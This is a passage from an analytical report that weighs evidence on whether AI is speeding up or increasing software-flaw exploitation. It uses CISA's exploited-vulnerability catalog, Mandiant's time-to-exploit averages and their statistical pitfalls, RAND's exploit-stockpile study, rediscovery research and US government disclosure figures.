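Most of the new entries were recent flaws. KBY Technologies found that 231 of the 324 had a 2026 identifier. Two reviews by Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network-equipment maker Cisco, help to date the change. Cisco Talos (2026) found that 46% of the flaws CISA had added by the end of June had identifiers from 2025 or earlier. By the end of September the figure was 33%, according to Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*. Combining the June percentage with KBY's totals gives an approximate split:

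| Identifier | January–June | July–27 November |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or earlier | 67 | 26 |
| 2026 | 79 | 152 |

Some of this shift happens every year, since few flaws have a current-year identifier in January. But additions of older flaws fell from about 11 a month to 5, so they can't account for any of the rise.

KBY Technologies also reports that old flaws fell from 22.3% of additions in 2025 to 13.0% in 2026. Some of that drop comes from its definition of "old", which is having an identifier from 2023 or earlier in both years. A flaw therefore had to be at least two calendar years old to qualify in 2025 and at least three in 2026.

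CISA marks flaws that it knows ransomware gangs have used. The number of marked entries was flat, at 28 in 2026 against 29 in the same part of 2025, but this is weak evidence that ransomware gangs had no part in the rise, because CISA often adds the mark later. Briefly's *CISA quietly updated ransomware flags on 59 flaws last year* describes changes that CISA made in 2025 without announcing them. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) counted 24 marked flaws among the 2025 additions soon after the year ended, but by November 2026 KBY found 29 in the first eleven months of 2025 alone. It is therefore fairer to compare this year's 28 with about 24, which would be a modest rise, well short of the 45% growth in the list.

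The number of vendors with at least one new entry rose from 92 to 123. KBY Technologies concludes that attackers are "reaching further down the list of products", but a longer list will usually include more vendors, and the average number of entries per vendor rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6. Cisco had the largest change, from 7 entries to 22, which accounts for 15 of the 100 extra entries.

### A higher count and a lower share

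Disclosures grew much faster than the catalog. Talos's quarterly figures compare each period with the same period in 2025, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Period of 2026 | CVEs published | KEV additions | KEV additions per CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | +49% | +13% | −24% |
| January–September | +105% | +37% | −33% |

In the first quarter, additions had been roughly in line with 2025, according to Cisco Talos (2026). CISA's monthly figures show increases of 11% through June and 34% through September, slightly smaller than those Talos gives. The difference has almost no effect on the last column.

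The September figure is 1.37 ÷ 2.05 = 0.67, a fall of a third. Rosendahl counted a little over 70,000 CVEs by the end of September. CISA had added 246 flaws by then, or about 0.35 for every 100 CVEs, compared with about 0.54 a year earlier. Someone who wanted to ask about AI uplift could easily have written either of two questions about the first nine months. A question on whether CISA would list more exploited flaws than in 2025 would have resolved Yes, and one on whether attackers would exploit a larger share of published flaws would have resolved No.

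Dontje and Yves Younan, both of Talos, argue in *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) that the gap should be reassuring. AI models are finding flaws in decades of old code, but disclosing a flaw doesn't produce a working exploit. Attackers need only enough working exploits to reach their targets, and they can reuse them against many organisations. Talos also expects the surge in disclosures to end, because the models are finding known types of bug, not a new one. Format string bugs, which let an attacker misuse the instructions a program uses to print text, became known as a class in 2000. Discoveries climbed until 2005, then declined as programmers cleared the backlog.

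Microsoft is the clearest example. It published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that Microsoft rated 85 of the October flaws critical and that attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415. One exploited flaw is 1% of a normal month's 100 but 0.07% of October's total, so the exploited share would fall even if attackers did nothing differently.

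Microsoft's entries in the catalog barely changed either, rising from 38 to 41 while its advisories grew roughly tenfold, even though attackers care a great deal about its products. This supports Talos's argument better than the worldwide totals do, because the totals include the extra identifiers from GitHub and VulnCheck.

The catalog lags behind attacks, and as Hinton points out, CISA may yet list flaws that vendors disclosed this autumn. The same delay affected the 2025 figures, so it changes the comparison only if its effect was larger in 2026, which it probably was. Talos's rate of nearly 200 CVEs a day implies about 36,000 by the end of June, so almost half of the 70,000 appeared in the three months before the September comparison. That left little time for attackers to exploit those flaws and for CISA to find out. On the same rough figures, the third quarter accounted for only about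 30% of the CVEs in the first nine months of 2025. The true fall in the exploited share may therefore be smaller than a third.

The share had not recovered by November. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by November 18, which puts KEV additions at about 0.3 per 100 CVEs. A better measure would follow each month's disclosures for the same length of time, as Mosk did by counting flaws exploited within a month of disclosure. It would also leave out flaws from earlier years, which appear among the KEV additions but not among the year's CVEs.

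Hinton also points out that the catalog counts distinct flaws, not attacks or break-ins. This limitation is more serious if, as Talos argues, attackers reuse a few reliable exploits, because AI could then help them carry out far more attacks without adding much to the list.

Rosendahl uses same-day listings as a rough check on zero-days. CISA listed 29% of the catalog's 2026 CVEs on the day they were published, which suggests that their exploitation was already known. The share for 2025 was 27%, and Rosendahl takes this as a sign that there is no "zero-day apocalypse". But if the catalog grows while that share stays level or rises slightly, the number of same-day listings also grows.

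### Other lists of exploited flaws

A count of exploited flaws also depends on whose list one uses. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes one, and so does CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage* shows how they stood on 30 November 2026:

| List | Entries | Also in CISA's catalog |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | 1,807 | – |
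| ENISA | 92 | 72 |
| CIRCL | 30 | 25 |

Together, the two European lists contain only 25 flaws that are missing from CISA's catalog. Neither list is large enough to replace the catalog, and a flaw's appearance in both a European list and CISA's catalog isn't independent confirmation that it was exploited, because ENISA's records can copy CISA's label.

The dates on these lists can be misleading. CISA listed the famous flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, in December 2021, but CIRCL's date for it is September 2026. ENISA's date for a flaw can be earlier than its decision to mark the flaw as exploited. The comparison shows ENISA 18 days ahead of CISA on CVE-2026-96951, but 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which records hourly checks of the lists, shows the flaw joining ENISA's exploited list on 29 October, 16 days after CISA listed it.

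The security company VulnCheck maintains a list that can include flaws CISA hasn't added to its catalog. In November 2026, more than 100 CVEs appeared for OpenEMR, a free medical-records system. VulnCheck, which had published many of them, set up vulnerable copies of OpenEMR as honeypots in seven countries. The first attacks came on 9 November, the day after the first batch of CVEs. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days, from 12 internet addresses and against eight flaws. VulnCheck added all eight to its list, but none was in CISA's catalog when Baines wrote on 4 December, although CISA's criteria accept attacks on honeypots as evidence of exploitation.

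Those eight flaws would have raised CISA's November figure of 42 by almost a fifth. They also show how much a count can depend on where researchers look. VulnCheck published identifiers, built the honeypots, recorded the attacks and then added the flaws to its list. Without the honeypots, the attackers might have gone unnoticed. The answer to a question based on VulnCheck's list would therefore depend partly on how many honeypots VulnCheck ran.

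Publishers can also remove or change entries after listing them. *Zero-Day Pressure Mounts as Newly Exploited Flaws Jump 20%* (Quinn, 2026) reports that CISA removed at least one entry in 2025, for a flaw in the security tool Velociraptor. Between 21 October and 24 November 2026, the change log shows no removals by CISA and one by ENISA, which removed a flaw the day after adding it. Changes to ransomware marks are more common. For example, CISA listed a flaw in Synology's storage devices on 18 November and changed its ransomware mark from "unknown" to "known" five days later. CISA publishes past versions of its data files, so a question writer can deal with these changes by naming the date of the version to use.

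### Why did additions jump?

CISA may have changed how it decides what to list. Under the old directive, every listing set a deadline for every civilian agency. Under the new one, listing is only one of four factors, so CISA might be more willing to add a flaw that few agencies need to fix quickly. The timing gives this little support. CISA (2026) announced the directive on 10 June, but it added 23 flaws in June and 26 in July, about the same as in the spring. The OpenEMR case does show that CISA could raise its count by accepting evidence that is already public.

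Staffing changes at CISA could lower or raise the count. With fewer analysts, CISA would probably take longer to list flaws, which would lower the count for a while. If it then hired people or automated some of the work, it might clear the backlog and produce a jump. Clearing a backlog of old flaws would have increased the number of additions with older identifiers, but that number fell. CISA could still have cleared a backlog of flaws from earlier in 2026.

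A new European law fits the timing much better. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws in products they sell in the European Union. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the online system for these reports was running by 14 September. The law's definition of exploitation, quoted in Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026), is very close to CISA's. Both require reliable evidence of malicious activity on a system without its owner's permission.

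The reports go to ENISA and to national response teams through a system with confidentiality protections. Brombach describes them as public, but ENISA's account doesn't support that. The law could still affect CISA's catalog indirectly, because a company that has to tell European authorities about an attack within a day has less reason to hide it from customers. Once the company publishes a notice, CISA has evidence that the flaw was exploited. Apple and Google's new labels for exploited flaws had a similar effect on Project Zero's count in 2021.

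CISA's additions rose above their earlier range in September, October and November, which were also the first three months of the reporting duty. Direct evidence of a connection is thin. If the reports were reaching CISA through ENISA, many flaws should have appeared on ENISA's list first. 0dayNews's comparison allows for at most six such cases after 11 September, excluding the false lead described above, while CISA added 121 flaws between 1 September and 27 November. The law could also have led companies to be more open about exploitation in their own notices, which this comparison would not detect. Counting how many vend notices mentioned exploitation before and after 11 September would be a better test. Until someone does that, it is unclear whether the law explains a large part of the jump or almost none of it.

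Attackers may also have had more flaws to exploit. Flaws with 2026 identifiers accounted for all of the rise since midyear, as one would expect if the surge in disclosures gave attackers more options. But the Microsoft figures suggest that this effect is weak, at least for that company, which had ten times as many advisories but only three more catalog entries.

Finally, attackers may have become more active or more capable. Google separately recorded 22 zero-days in August alone, which a change in CISA's practices would not explain, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. However, Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. That figure could be far too low, since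 an exploit that AI helped to write may look like any other. If AI is helping attackers turn patches into exploits, the effect should be easier to see in how soon attacks begin than in how many flaws CISA lists.

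## Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a flaw's patch or disclosure and its first known exploitation. If AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, this number should fall. Mandiant's average, the best known, fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to an estimated −7 days for 2025. But that average combines n-days, where the gap depends partly on how fast someone wrote an exploit, with zero-days, where the gap is a negative number showing how long attackers had been using the flaw before the patch came out.

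### What M-Trends draws on

The latest figures appear in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. In these investigations, Mandiant's consultants try to establish how attackers broke into an organisation, what they did and how long they stayed. The report can therefore give the share of break-ins that began with an exploit, which can't be worked out from Google's count or CISA's catalog.

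Exploits were the most common way for attackers to get in for the sixth year running, but their share of break-ins has been falling. Mandiant put it at 38% for 2023. The 2025 edition of M-Trends, which covers 2024, had 33%, according to FIR Risk's *Best of E52*, and the 2026 edition has 32% for 2025. Over the same three years, the average time-to-exploit fell from 5 days to −7, so attackers could be exploiting flaws earlier without using exploits in a larger share of break-ins. The share can fall even if the number of exploits doesn't, because growth in any other method reduces it. Voice phishing, in which attackers talk employees into giving them access over the phone, became the second most common method in 2025.

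The sample leaves out break-ins that nobody noticed and those that victims handled without Mandiant. The 32% figure also covers only investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the intruders got in. Intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so evidence of how they entered had often disappeared. These intruders concentrated on edge devices, where exploits are a common way in, so the missing cases may well include many exploits.

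The exploit share also omits some attacks that used exploits. When one group breaks in and hands its access to another, Mandiant records the second group's entry as a "prior compromise", even if the first group used an exploit. Such handovers led to 30% of ransomware attacks in 2025, twice the 2024 share, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026). The exploit share excludes attacks on flaws without a CVE as well.

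### The published series

Mandiant credits the time-to-exploit average in M-Trends to GTIG; the figure does not come from those investigations. Mandiant gives averages of 63 days for 2018, −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, measured from the release of a patch. Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* summarises an earlier analysis for 2021 and 2022, and Pernet's *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* covers another for 2023.

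| Period | Average time-to-exploit | Flaws analysed | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | – | – |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

The sample in the first row comes from *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), which analysed flaws from January 2018 to September 2019. *Think Fast* gives no overall average, so the match with the 63-day figure is inferred from the dates.

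Zero-days must be part of the 2023 average. Of the 41 n-days that year, 5 took a day or less to exploit, 7 more took up to a week, 11 up to a month, 16 up to six months and 2 longer still. Placing every flaw at the fast end of its range gives the lowest possible total:

(5 × 0) + (7 × 1) + (11 × 7) + (16 × 30) + (2 × 180) = 924 days

The n-days alone therefore averaged at least 924 ÷ 41, or about 22 days. Even without the two slowest, they averaged at least 14 days. The published average of 5 days is possible only if it includes the 97 zero-days. The averages for 2024 and 2025 must also include zero-days, because they are negative and n-days alone can't average below zero.

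The rule for choosing flaws changed during the series. Metrick and colleagues included flaws that attackers exploited in their period even if they were much older. Two had identifiers from 2010 and 2012, and the first known attacks on them came in 2019. If those gaps were eight and six years, they would total about 5,100 days, or 85 days when averaged over the 60 flaws in the sample, which is more than the published average of 63 days. Either Mandiant left such cases out of the average, or zero-days offset them.

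The analysis for 2023 covered only flaws disclosed that year and came out in October 2024, so no flaw in it could have a gap of more than 22 months. Switching from the older rule to this one would lower the average even if attackers behaved as before. The cutoff matters most for the latest figure, because GTIG made its 2025 estimate within months of the year's end. That estimate could not have included a flaw disclosed in December 2025 that attackers first used the following autumn. Slow n-days that come to light later will raise the 2025 average, while newly discovered zero-day attacks will lower it.

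The figures also depend on the starting point, which Pernet describes as the patch and Rigby as public disclosure. In the sample of Metrick and colleagues, patches came an average of nine days after disclosure, so timing the same attacks from disclosure would add nine days to the average. That is a large difference compared with the total change of 12 days from 2023 to 2025.

### One set of flaws behind two figures

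Mandiant's speed figures and Google's zero-day count are not independent, because Google owns Mandiant. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, gives the 2023 sample as 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. Stone and Sadowski also reported 97 zero-days for that year. Casey Charrier, one of the two Mandiant researchers Pernet quotes on the speed figures, is also the first author of Google's zero-day review for 2025.

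The overlap is easy to miss because the two publications carry different names. If GTIG finds ten more zero-days, Google's count goes up and the average time-to-exploit goes down. Treating the second change as confirmation of the first would mean counting the same ten flaws twice. CISA's catalog is a better check because another organisation compiles it, but it isn't fully independent, since CISA can use what Google publishes as evidence of exploitation.

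### How an average turns negative

Suppose that attackers exploit five flaws in a year. Four are n-days, which they first use 2, 3, 5 and 10 days after the patch. The fifth is a zero-day, which they had been using for 60 days when the patch came out. The average is

(2 + 3 + 5 + 10 − 60) ÷ 5 = −8 days

The n-days alone average 5 days. Attackers struck before the patch for only one flaw in five here, yet the overall average is −8 days, so a negative average doesn't mean that attackers usually strike before the patch. Kutscher takes the −7 days for 2025 to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is true, but the evidence for it is the number of zero-days, not the average.

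The average can fall a long way without anyone writing exploits faster:

| Change to the example | Average of all flaws | Average of n-days |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −8 | 5 |
| Attackers use a second zero-day for 60 days | −16.7 | 5 |
| Investigators find that the zero-day attacks began 30 days earlier than they thought | −14 | 5 |
| The vendor takes 30 days longer to patch the zero-day | −14 | 5 |
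| Investigators find that attackers used the 10-day flaw 30 days before its patch | −16 | 3.3 |
| Attackers exploit every n-day twice as fast | −10 | 2.5 |

Doubling the speed of n-day exploitation is the change AI would be most likely to cause, but it moves the overall average least. Finding earlier attacks lowers the average by three or four times as much. In the fifth row even the n-day average falls, because the slowest n-day turns out to have been a zero-day. Better detection can also raise the overall average. If defenders had caught the zero-day attacks early enough for the vendor to release a patch 20 days after they began instead of 60, the average would be 0.

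Real data have the same weakness. First attacks often have no public date, or only a vague one such as "Q2 2023", in which case Mandiant uses the latest plausible day. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that better detection may have uncovered zero-days that would have gone unnoticed in earlier years. The 2025 figure also depends heavily on a few long-running attacks. If the average covers the 127 exploited vulnerabilities that GTIG counted for that year, two zero-days that attackers had each used for a year would account for nearly all of the fall from −1 to −7.

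People also misread the average as a deadline for patching. When Mandiant published its figure of five days for 2023, Information Security Buzz quoted a security executive as saying that what once took a month to patch "now requires action within just five days". Attacks on 97 of the 138 flaws began before there was a patch. Defenders had over three weeks on average to patch the other 41, although attacks on five of them began within a day.

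The 2026 data could produce a stranger result. Zero-days were about 71% of the exploited vulnerabilities that GTIG counted in 2025, using the annual review's 90, but only about 62% in the first eight months of 2026, because n-days grew faster. Suppose that in 2025 n-days averaged 20 days and zero-days −18, which gives an overall average of −7. Now suppose that in 2026 attackers exploit n-days in 15 days instead of 20, while the zero-day average stays the same:

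(0.38 × 15) + (0.62 × −18) = −5.5 days

The average time-to-exploit rises even though attackers have become faster. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) extends the Mandiant trend to −10 days for 2026. A forecaster who did the same could be right that AI speeds up attackers and still predict the wrong figure.

### Why speed could still reveal AI

A better measure of speed would exclude zero-days and, for n-days, count the time from patch to exploitation. AI's effect would probably appear there before it appeared in the number of exploited flaws, because a patch reveals where the flaw was, and GTIG suggested that attackers may be using AI to turn that information into an exploit. This work takes skill and time, but success is easy to check by running the exploit on an unpatched copy, and AI agents are good at tasks of this kind. In controlled tests, Claude Mythos Preview went from a published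 CVE to a working exploit within hours, though xm4ch1ne rightly treats this as a measure of capability that doesn't belong in the same data series as real attacks.

The number of exploited flaws won't necessarily change in the same way. Talos argues that attackers need only enough exploits to reach their targets. But they gain a lot from getting one a week sooner, while most victims are still unpatched.

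One group of attackers was exploiting CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. A count of exploited flaws records the activity of all six groups as one entry. The flaw would also make exploitation look slower in an average time-to-exploit that includes zero-days. If the patch came out with the disclosure, the flaw would count as 4 days, well above the 2025 average of −7.

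Rapid7, which is not part of Google, also reports fast exploitation. For the third quarter of 2026, it found that attackers were exploiting high-severity flaws in three days, according to Townsend. The trend was already downward. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) gives Rapid7's figures for serious flaws in the two previous years:

| Rapid7's figures for high- and critical-severity flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
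|---|---|---|
| Newly disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 | 146 |
| Median days from publication to listing in the KEV catalog | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Mean time-to-exploit, in days | 61.0 | 28.5 |

The mean is far above the median because a few flaws take months. It is also unclear what the mean measures. CSO Online calls it time-to-exploit, but xm4ch1ne describes the same numbers as the time until a flaw joins CISA's catalog. If xm4ch1ne is right, the mean and median would both fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers were no faster. The European reporting duty that began in September 2026 could also lower them by bringing evidence of attacks out sooner.

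VulnCheck's OpenEMR honeypots, which drew attacks within a day, avoid this problem because they record attacks as they arrive. But VulnCheck built them for a large number of new flaws in one product, so we can infer little from their timing about n-days in general.

### Fast exploitation before capable AI

Attackers were already fast when AI could not have helped them much. Metrick and colleagues found that in 2018 and 2019 attackers exploited two flaws within hours of the patch, and nine within two days of someone publishing exploit code or a demonstration. Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 notable flaws and attacks from 2022 and found attackers had exploited 56% of the flaws within a week of disclosure. It called this a 12% rise over 2021 and an 87% rise over 2020, so the share was about 30% in 2020 and 50% in 2021. Nearly all of this exploitation happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November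 2022.

The median for those 2022 flaws was one day, compared with the three days that Rapid7 reports for late 2026. The difference is more likely due to different samples than to attackers slowing down. A list of notable flaws will favour those that attackers exploited quickly, since a rush of attacks is one of the things that makes a flaw notable.

Mandiant's series has the same timing problem. The average time-to-exploit fell by 70 days from 2018–2019 to 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, three years before Mythos. Part of the drop in 2023 was probably real, with attackers exploiting n-days sooner. In earlier years, at least a quarter of n-days had gone more than six months before the first known attack, but in 2023 only two of 41 did, according to CPO Magazine. The average was lowest in 2025, but Mandiant does not consider that a year in which breaches were the direct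 result of AI.

Several groups attacking the same flaw within days isn't new either. In 2018 Russian state hackers were exploiting a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player within eight days of its disclosure. A North Korean group had already used it as a zero-day, and another North Korean group and financially motivated criminals began using it within about a month. In 2025 at least four groups exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch, and GTIG tracked six more afterwards. Six groups in a week, as with BeyondTrust, is fast by comparison, but one person can write an exploit that the others copy, buy or download. Unless investigators recover the exploits and find that they differ, the six attacks are weak evidence that each group can write exploits quickly.

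Public exploit code explains only some of the speed. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant found no consistent link in the 2023 data between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks. No attacks are known for 72% of the flaws that had both media coverage and a public exploit or demonstration. Two cases that Pernet describes suggest why the link is inconsistent.

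A flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, became public in March 2023, but nobody published technical details for more than three months. Then researchers showed how to exploit it, and others turned the method into ready-made tools. Attacks began a day after an improved tool came out and peaked two days later at 1.3 million in one day. Exploiting the flaw took little more than adding a specific line to a web request. A flaw in Fortinet's VPN software had public demonstrations within two days of its disclosure in June 2023, but the first known attack came four months later. An attacker had to corrupt the device's memory in a precise way and get past several protections, so most of the work remained even after the demonstrations were public.

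AI should make the most difference to flaws like Fortinet's, where a patch exists but reliable exploit code does not and would take an expert weeks or months to write. If attackers began to exploit such flaws within days, shared tools would be a much less convincing explanation for the speed. A useful measure would cover only these flaws and follow each for the same number of days after its patch. It would also need a baseline from before 2023, because attackers were already exploiting n-days faster by then. The published averages don't separate these flaws from easier ones, so a fall to three days could come entirely from easy flaws with ready-made exploits.

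## Exploit stockpiles: the RAND study and government holdings

Google, CISA and Mandiant can record an exploit only after somebody has used it, and many working exploits are never used. A stockpile is a set of undisclosed exploits held by a government, company or criminal group. If AI helped these holders write more exploits and they stockpiled the extra ones, their capability would grow but none of the figures discussed so far would change. AI could also speed up rediscovery, which is when other people independently find the same flaws. Rediscovery shrinks stockpiles because vendors then fix the flaws. The best data on stockpiles come from before AI could help much with writing exploits or rediscovering flaws.

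### RAND's private dataset

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studies 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a group of vulnerability researchers, given the pseudonym BUSBY. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a rough stand-in for a government's stockpile.

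By March 2016, the public still didn't know about the flaws behind 79 of the exploits. Outsiders had found and disclosed 75, and BUSBY had disclosed 8 itself. Vendors had removed another 21 by rewriting their code, apparently without realising it contained security flaws. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average from the day BUSBY finds the flaw to the day the flaw becomes public. Many of the flaws were still secret, so they extrapolated with a model in which the risk of exposure is the same every year. A quarter of the exploits last less than about 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. They found no type of flaw or software that reliably lasted longer, although the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

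They also calculated what share of a stockpile outsiders expose in a year. For each one-year period, they took the exploits whose flaws were not yet public at the start and worked out the share that became public by the end. The median was 5.76%, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so the share must have been much higher in some years than in others.

That rate looks low next to the average life. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly loss of

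1 − e^(−1/6.9) = 13.5%

Part of the gap probably comes from using a median, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. Yearly losses of 0%, 5% and 30% have a median of 5% but a mean of almost 12%. The two figures also cover different exploits, because the life expectancy is based on only 127 of the 207 and leaves out some, such as flaws in abandoned products, which will never get a patch. A holder of 200 exploits would lose about 11 a year at the published rate of 5.7% and 27 at the rate implied by the average life, so anyone who uses the published rate in a model should also try the higher one.

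BUSBY took a median of 22 days to get from finding a flaw to having a working exploit. It finished 71% of its exploits within a month, though one took 955 days. Cutting the median to a few hours would add less than 1% to the useful life of an exploit that lasts 6.9 years. AI would mainly benefit a holder of zero-days by letting the same staff produce more exploits.

### Why other estimates of rediscovery are higher

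Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rediscovery rates using records of flaws reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party also reported it. In practice, the second report had to come before the patch, because there is little reason to report a flaw that is already public.

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
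|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The figure for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is unreliable. OpenSSL's records list only one discoverer for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

The two studies got different results partly because they measured different things. RAND measured how often the public found a flaw that one private group already held. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties found the same flaw, and many of those parties were searching the same few products for the same rewards. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report.

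The flaws also differ, because BUSBY kept those it could turn into useful exploits, while people report all sorts of flaws to vendors, including many that are easy to find. The kind of flaw seems to affect how often it is rediscovered. In figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the company's researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down. If the flaws in stockpiles are harder to find than even the severe ones that people report, a rediscovery rate taken from bug reports will be too high for a stockpile.

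The choice of statistic also explains some of the disagreement. RAND's average life implies a yearly rate of 13.5%, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found for the three larger products. That could be a coincidence, because their rate doesn't cover a full year. It covers the time between a report and a patch, which may be a few weeks.

Neither study measured how often a rival government finds a flaw and also keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry most about this. Herr and colleagues first suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. They withdrew that calculation in a revision three months later, because no public research shows how the flaws that governments hold differ from others. Nobody therefore knows how many of the zero-days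 in a count someone else had already found and kept secret.

### Time in use before discovery

Even an exploit in active use can stay out of the records for a long time. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files that antivirus programs had linked to known flaws and searched older download records for the same files. If a file had appeared on a computer before its flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

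Researchers found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months by then, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days (about 10 months). Most hit very few computers, which helps explain why nobody noticed them.

Security researchers had previously recognised only 7 of the 18 (39%) as zero-days. The true share was probably lower, because the method can't find attacks on flaws that never became public. The sample is too small and too old to estimate the detected share in the product formula for 2026, but it shows that the share can be well below one half. The delay also means that a sudden rise in the count can reflect attacks that began months earlier. If the delay were still about 8 months, many of the zero-days that Google counted in August 2026 would have been in use since around the start of the year,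 before Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos.

Newer estimates of how long flaws last are harder to compare with RAND's. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, used public records up to August 2022, so their data also come from before capable AI. They found the longest average lifespans, roughly three years, in IT infrastructure such as business servers and home routers. They measured each lifespan from the product's last major release before the flaw was discovered, because the date the flaw entered the code is usually unknown. This understates the lifespan of flaws older than that release. Their sample also includes only flaws that were eventually found and patched, while RAND's method allows for those that were still secret. The difference between their three years and RAND's 6.9 is therefore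 not evidence that exploits had started to expire sooner.

### What is known of government holdings

U.S. officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

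Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw. The agency that found the flaw recommends an outcome, other agencies have five days to respond, and a board drawn from offensive and defensive agencies votes if they disagree. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year, or within a day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting it. Agencies can skip the review for flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or obtained from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding.

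The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contains the first published totals. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 29 new submissions and 10 that it had withheld in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't track how many the vendors patched. Under the statute (GovInfo), the number of flaws submitted for review goes to Congress in a classified report, so the public can't work out how many the government kept.

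The government has said in the past that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held for the new submissions of 2023, of which it disclosed 29, there were at most about 32 (29 ÷ 0.9), and it kept no more than three. But it also released ten older flaws that year, about three years' worth of withholding at that pace. It may have kept more in earlier years, or the 90% may include flaws that it disclosed only after using them for some time. These figures exclude flaws that skip the review, which could outnumber those reviewed.

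Zero Day notes that the reason for releasing the ten is also secret. If the government released them because other countries had begun exploiting them, they would be rare evidence of how often rivals find the same flaws. A flaw the government discloses doesn't go on Google's list either, unless somebody has detected attacks that used it.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Often no patch exists by then, so the state can learn about usable flaws without finding or buying them. The number it has exploited is not public. GTIG's yearly figures for Chinese espionage groups have both fallen and risen under the rule, so it is hard to infer the rule's effect from them. But the rule is a source of exploits unrelated to AI, and anyone attributing a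 rise in Chinese zero-days to AI would need to account for it.

### Twice the exploits, the same count

A simple model shows how a stockpile can grow without affecting the records:

stock at year's end = stock at start + new exploits − exploits lost to rediscovery − exploits caught in use

As before, an exploit enters the record only if the holder uses it and defenders detect it.

A hypothetical holder has 200 exploits, makes 20 more a year and uses 5 a year. If defenders detect half of those it uses, it adds two or three entries a year to the public record. If AI doubles its production to 40 a year and it still uses 5, it adds no more entries than before, even though doubled output is uplift on any reasonable definition.

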